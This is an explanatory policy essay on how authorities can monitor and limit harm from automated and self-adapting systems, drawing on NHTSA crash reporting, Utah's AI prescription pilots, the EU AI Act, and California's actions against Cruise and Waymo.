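A crash report that does not identify the software is of little use for finding a faulty version, even if only the maker updates the product. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a case where the version was known. NHTSA identified 16 crashes of cars using Avride's software, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and opened an investigation in May 2026. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because software older than version RC-01-05 could make them change lanes without yielding.

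A version name would not identify exactly what each car was running if the cars had also adjusted themselves. The developer could add a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the model and its settings. Changing a single parameter changes the code, so an inspector could compare codes to tell whether two robots were running the same model with the same settings. To see how they differed, the inspector would need the stored versions. If the model takes up 500 megabytes and changes every night, full copies would need about 180 gigabytes per robot per year. Storing only the changes would usually take less.

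The fingerprint should go into every log entry as well as the accident report. Otherwise investigators could identify the version that hit somebody but not the version involved in a near miss the week before.

### Secrecy and privacy

NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational domain, and the written account of what happened. The agency still sees these items, but outside researchers may not. The same items would help researchers most in connecting a crash with a change to the system. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the written accounts, and some companies had blacked out the entire text.

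They propose that the agency forbid complete redaction and replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard codes for damage such as a scratched bumper or broken glass. Companies would also have to report their mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising. At present, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash. IIHS's president, quoted in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), considers the present system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

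These proposals would do companies little harm, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from a mileage total or a code for a broken headlight. Companies have a better case for protecting the details of a model, but an authority could publish the model's fingerprint without revealing anything about how it works.

Privacy is a harder problem because useful data often describe people. Researchers need to know where a crash happened so they can compare it with human driving nearby. Waymo notes that NHTSA dropped postcodes from its form in June 2025 and restored them in September. But a postcode and a date can be enough for neighbours to recognise who was hurt. The agency could give exact locations to approved researchers and publish only the district.

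Privacy is especially hard to protect when the system is a care robot, because its cameras may record a person undressing. The robot could send the developer daily counts of lifts, falls and refused requests, and keep the video encrypted in the home for 30 days. An authority could see the video only after an incident or with the person's consent. But the counts would cover only events that somebody had thought to track. To find unexpected problems, the authority would also need a small sample of full recordings from volunteers, who may not be typical of the people who need the robot's help.

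## What can an authority do to limit harm?

An authority can limit harm by limiting a system's first release to a few people, restricting where it works, ordering the developer to correct it, or taking it out of use. The authority can act fastest when it can change the system's permit itself, because it does not have to wait for a repair or a court. Nearly all experience so far comes from products that their makers update. There seems to be no public case of an authority forcing the removal of something a product had learned in use.

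### From mild to severe

| Measure | Example of a legal basis | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | Agreements under Utah's AI law | Weeks or months per stage |
| Limits on place, speed or users | California's permits for driverless cars | Days |
| Order to correct | Article 79 of the EU AI Act | The developer gets at most 15 working days |
| Freezing or reversing an adaptation | No separate power in the AI Act, but an order to correct could include it | Minutes or hours, if the developer has stored earlier versions |
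| Recall | US vehicle safety law | Days to announce, often weeks or months to repair |
| Suspension | California's permits | Immediate |
| Fines | The AI Act: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of high-risk duties | Months or years |

Harsh measures can take effect sooner than milder ones. Suppose a faulty update makes a fleet of parcel robots injure two more people a week than before. If the authority restricts the robots after three days, about one extra person is injured. If the robots keep working for the eight weeks the developer needs to write a correction, 16 extra people are injured. A fine a year later prevents none of these injuries, though it may make other developers more careful.

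An authority can restrict where and how fast a system operates at first, then loosen those restrictions. *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Automotive Fleet, 2018) describes the state's first permit for tests without a safety driver, which confined Waymo's cars to a mapped area and to roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph (105 km/h). *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News) reports that in November 2025 the state widened the areas where Waymo could carry passengers, which had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and parts of the Los Angeles area.

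Limits on what a system may be used for protect people only if the authority sets them. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, criticise a 2017 German law that permits automated driving functions for their "intended purpose" but lets the carmaker define that purpose.

A limit can also be temporary. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state's 2026 rules let emergency officials tell a developer to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. This gives officials a direct way to move driverless cars that block ambulances. A developer that ignores the request risks permit restrictions or suspension.

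Moving vehicles out of one place may send them to a less suitable one. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains its proposed rules, notes that police may have to divert heavy driverless lorries from freeways to roads outside their normal routes. Before relying on a power to move a system, an authority should therefore check that the system can handle the likely diversions, or at least stop safely.

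### Freezing and reversing what a system has learned

A system that changes itself requires two further measures. Freezing stops the managing system from making more changes, and reversing restores an earlier configuration.

Suppose an authority finds that parcel robots have raised their own speed limit from 4 to 6.4 km/h over two years. Freezing their learning leaves the limit at 6.4 km/h, so the danger remains. Restoring the original version brings the limit back to 4 km/h, but if the robots keep learning and raise it by 2% a month, it will pass 6 km/h again within 21 months. The authority therefore has to order both measures, and the developer has to change the goal or the permitted range before learning resumes.

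Reversing can also remove useful changes. If the robots learned to recognise red kerbs during the same two years, the original version might drive into the road. The authority should ask for the newest version that passes all safety tests. If the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared, the developer can find the right one among 24 monthly versions in about five rounds of testing, by halving the range each time.

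The simplest option would be to make both measures a condition of approval. Before release, the developer would have to show that it can stop learning on every robot and restore any stored version within, say, an hour. A robot that has lost its connection would not receive the command, so it should automatically stop adapting after a day without contact.

For some products, these milder measures are also safer than suspension. If an authority takes a care robot out of use, an 80-year-old man may have nobody to help him out of his chair. Limiting the robot to 40% of the lifting would harm him less.

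### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams. The app asks patients about their medical history and scans their faces. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app accepts only mild to moderate acne and refers other cases to a doctor.

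ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages of doctor review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month (some press reports say weekly), along with every side effect and every case the AI has passed on to a doctor. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

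The target of no serious adverse events can detect only gross failures. By the same calculation as for the water heater, a clean record with 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and one with 500 patients with a rate of up to 0.6%. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of a clean record over 500 patients would be

0.999^500 ≈ 61%

The agreement target works better against common errors than rare ones. An AI whose prescriptions doctors would reject 10% of the time has a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100 cases, and one with a 7% rejection rate has a 29% chance. But if one user in 300 has a different disease that looks like acne, there is a 72% chance that no such patient is among the first 100. The target also gives the same weight to a doctor who prefers another cream as to one who notices that the patient doesn't have acne.

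The doctors also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, and people tend to accept automated advice. Nolla Health could get a more reliable figure by having some doctors write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, then comparing the two.

In the third stage, doctors will be slow to detect changes from the sample. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, so that doctors review 100 of them, and its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. As with the radiology scans, they would need about 900 reviews to notice, which would take nine months. The first two stages take up at least 12 weeks of the year-long pilot, so doctors might notice a doubling at the start of the third stage only as the pilot ended. The review of side effects should reveal an obvious reaction such as burning skin sooner, but it won't reveal a cream that has no effect.

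These thresholds apply to the version that the doctors examined. Nolla Health has not described an AI that learns from its patients, so any change would probably come from a company update. After a large update, the state should send the AI back to the first stage, or at least to the second.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months without endorsing the product. The contract gives patients some protection that does not depend on thresholds. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and all parties must consent in writing to any change to its safety protocol.

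### Who decides whether a pilot continues?

A dispute over an earlier Utah pilot suggests that thresholds are not enough if authorities disagree about who should apply them. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Neither state nor federal law allows this in principle, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

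In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the AI office suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The AI office declined, and in October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's (2026) *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

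The board's medical expertise is hard to dispute, but it does not prove that the pilot was dangerous. According to the National Law Review, the measures Doctronic must share with the board include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Neither would show whether a patient should have stopped taking a drug. To settle the disagreement, the state could have doctors examine a random sample of the pilot's patients and count the renewals they would have refused.

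### Supervised test schemes

Utah's pilots are an example of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, sometimes with exemptions from the usual rules. Every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the developer and the authority agree on a plan for testing the system. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act. The developer remains liable for any damage. The authority can stop the test if nobody can reduce a significant risk. After the test, the developer receives a report that it can use as evidence in the conformity assessment.

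Britain's medicines and devices agency has run a scheme for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since 2024. One of the first products it accepted was a tool that monitors other AI products in hospitals for declining performance. The results published so far are mainly lessons about what evidence a regulator should ask for and which risks existing rules handle badly. These lessons help the agency write better guidance, but they don't measure whether the scheme prevents harm to patients.

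Sandboxes could fill the largest gap in the evidence, because an authority could use one to compare products that learn with products that don't. Suppose it chose 40 parcel robots at random, let 20 of them learn, and kept the software of the other 20 fixed, with both groups working on similar streets. If each robot had 100 encounters with pedestrians a day, each group would have 180,000 encounters in 90 days. If the robots that didn't learn failed to give way in 1% of encounters and the learning robots in 1.1%, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the encounters were largely independent. A test of this size would be far too small to compare rates of serious injury.

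Developers volunteer for sandboxes, so participants may be more careful than the average company. Sandbox results are therefore likely to look better than those of a general release.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) gave Cruise and Waymo permits to charge the public for rides in autonomous vehicles. Cruise's permit at first allowed this only in parts of the city, at night, and at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

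On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. According to the DMV's suspension order, the next day Cruise showed officials a video that ended with the first stop. The DMV learned from another agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on 13 October.

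Cruise disputed this account. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video but had internet trouble, and that employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. In both accounts, officials left the meeting without learning the most important fact, that the car had moved again with somebody under it.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect because it considered the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The law let the DMV act immediately, but the suspension came 22 days after the accident. Half of that delay was due to missing information, since the DMV did not have the full video for the first 11 days.

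In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after such a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These sums were tiny for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the right to carry passengers was a far more serious penalty and probably a better deterrent.

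### The freeway bar on Waymo

California's action against Waymo was narrower. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company recalled thousands of cars in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 where work was under way, and another appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

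The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV therefore acted on near misses, which was sensible because a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could easily kill a worker.

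Waymo also paused freeway rides outside California. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where the company had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One state's order thus changed Waymo's service in other states, although the company could have ignored the order there.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole fleet. A software recall does not usually require owners to return anything, since the developer sends an update. Waymo was still working on the update for closed lanes when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls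 covering its robotaxi*.

The federal recall required Waymo to provide a remedy, but it would not by itself have kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The state DMV could do that immediately, though it could not repair the cars.

Because of the restriction, passengers who would have used the freeway may now travel on city streets, where their cars meet many more pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers does not show which route is safer, because it leaves out freeways.

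Waymo's response was narrower than Cruise's suspension partly because the danger was easier to isolate. An authority can restrict one kind of road if it trusts the company's information about the others. Once the DMV believed that Cruise had misrepresented a crash, it had little reason to trust the company's data from any street.

Both fleets changed mainly through updates from their makers. A self-adaptive fleet would be harder to restrict in this way, because cars in different cities might have learned different responses to the same road closure.

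### How does an authority know that the correction worked?

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The June recall is a reason for caution because cars entered construction zones again within five months.

Another recall raises similar doubts. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had finished updating its software to keep its cars from passing school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began to examine this remedy on 6 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was complete. The update may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and incidents could have risen even if each car made fewer mistakes. To find out, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update.

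An authority should set the test before it sees the results. Suppose the cars in a fleet wrongly enter one in every 1,000 closed lanes they meet. If a correction had no effect, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 closures without a mistake (0.999^1000). To show at the 95% level that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000, the fleet would need to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake.

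Waymo cannot collect these data on California's freeways with no one in the driver's seat. But the restriction applies to the deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so tests with a human driver ready to take over still seem to be allowed. Such tests could provide realistic evidence at lower risk. For a self-adaptive car, the authority would also have to require the developer to freeze the relevant software during the test, or the data from the 3,000 closures would come from many different versions.

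### Staff, skills and the developer's data

An authority with strong powers can do little if it has too few staff to use them. EU countries had to designate their authorities under the AI Act by August 2025. Many were late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

Article 70 of the Act requires countries to give these authorities enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection and safety risks, but does not specify a number. If a country had 500 high-risk products, each updated monthly, and an expert needed two days to examine each update, the work would take 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time experts. If the same products changed themselves every night, the authority would need more than 1,600.

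No country is likely to employ that many people for this, so authorities will have to examine the limits on change and then inspect a sample of products. They could also concentrate on products that could kill somebody. There might be 25 of these among the 500 products, and three experts could examine every monthly update to them.

Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah uses outside evaluators to make up for some of its lack of staff. Its agreement with Nolla Health lets the company share patient data with auditors the state has vetted, if the company removes information that could identify patients. The auditors bring skills that a small office cannot keep on staff. But they work with data the company collected, so they may miss patients whose side effects never reached its records.

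The same dependence caused the trouble with Cruise, where the DMV saw the decisive video only when the company supplied it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives authorities access to documentation and to training and test data. Authorities can also demand the source code, but only if it is necessary for the assessment and if tests based on the other material have proved insufficient. These powers do not guarantee that the developer recorded the right things. After a serious accident, an authority should be able to copy the logs directly from the machine before the developer selects from them.

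### A standing commission and a deposit

Voeneky and Schmidt propose a more ambitious system called adaptive regulation, meant to supplement approvals before sale and liability claims. They argue that approvals can be easy to circumvent, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal as examples. Liability claims come after the damage, and a company can limit what it pays through settlements or bankruptcy. The proposal's definition of AI includes systems that learn by themselves.

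Under the proposal, a commission of independent experts first decides whether a product is high-risk. It then describes possible accidents, estimates their cost and likelihood, and sets a sum that the company must pay into a fund before it can sell the product. The company has to develop a test procedure and collect data after release. The experts re-evaluate the product regularly, perhaps every year, and can change the sum. The fund pays for damage that the product causes. If it causes none, the company gets its money back after a period such as five to ten years.

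Suppose a company wants to release 1,000 parcel robots, and the commission describes three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Cost | Expected per year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken bone | €50,000 | 10 | €500,000 |
| Permanent disability | €3 million | 0.05 | €150,000 |
| A learned fault that injures 40 people | €2 million | 0.02 | €40,000 |

The average cost is €690,000 a year. A deposit of that size would run out in any year with a serious accident, whereas €5.5 million would cover ten broken bones plus both rare accidents. If the company could otherwise earn 8% on its money, the larger deposit would cost it €440,000 a year, or €440 per robot.

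A deposit suits a self-adaptive product mainly because the amount can change when the product does. If the robots became more dangerous through learning, the commission could demand a larger deposit. This would give the developer a financial reason to keep the changes within safe limits, which an approval that stays the same for years does not.

The cost would be hardest on small companies. A start-up with only 50 robots could still cause one permanent disability, so it would need a deposit of at least €3 million. At 8%, that comes to €4,800 per robot per year. Voeneky and Schmidt would let the experts take a company's finances into account, but a smaller deposit for a poor company would give less protection to its victims, who need the fund most. Compulsory insurance might work better, since an insurer can spread a rare loss over many companies.

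A yearly review is also too slow for a product that changes every night. A commission could name events that trigger an immediate review, such as a measured stopping distance above the assessed limit. More frequent reviews would cost more and delay useful changes. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), a report on three workshops about autonomous systems, warns that overly strict requirements may stifle innovation while overly weak ones put the public at risk. That is true but doesn't help a commission decide how strict to be. To decide, it would have to compare the harm it expects during a delay with the harm it expects from the change, and publish both estimates.

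If a company loses its whole refund after any damage, it has a strong reason to settle quietly with an injured pedestrian or dispute the cause. The fund should instead deduct only the compensation it has paid, and impose a separate penalty for accidents the company failed to report.

The most serious worry may be capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Few people understand these systems well, and many of them work for developers or hope to. The Utah AI office has a related difficulty, because it runs a programme to try out new AI products and also decides whether to stop them. It may have been right to keep the Doctronic pilot going, but the decision would have been more convincing from an office that had not approved the pilot.

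A standing commission would reduce this problem only if its members had no financial ties to the companies, published their reasons, and included people who represent patients, workers or pedestrians. It should also have no power to accept lower safety in return for money. Voeneky and Schmidt suggest that a society could lower the threshold for market entry if the deposit ensures compensation for all damage. That might be acceptable for a robot that can do no worse than scratch parked cars, but pedestrians have not agreed to risk their lives in return for compensation.
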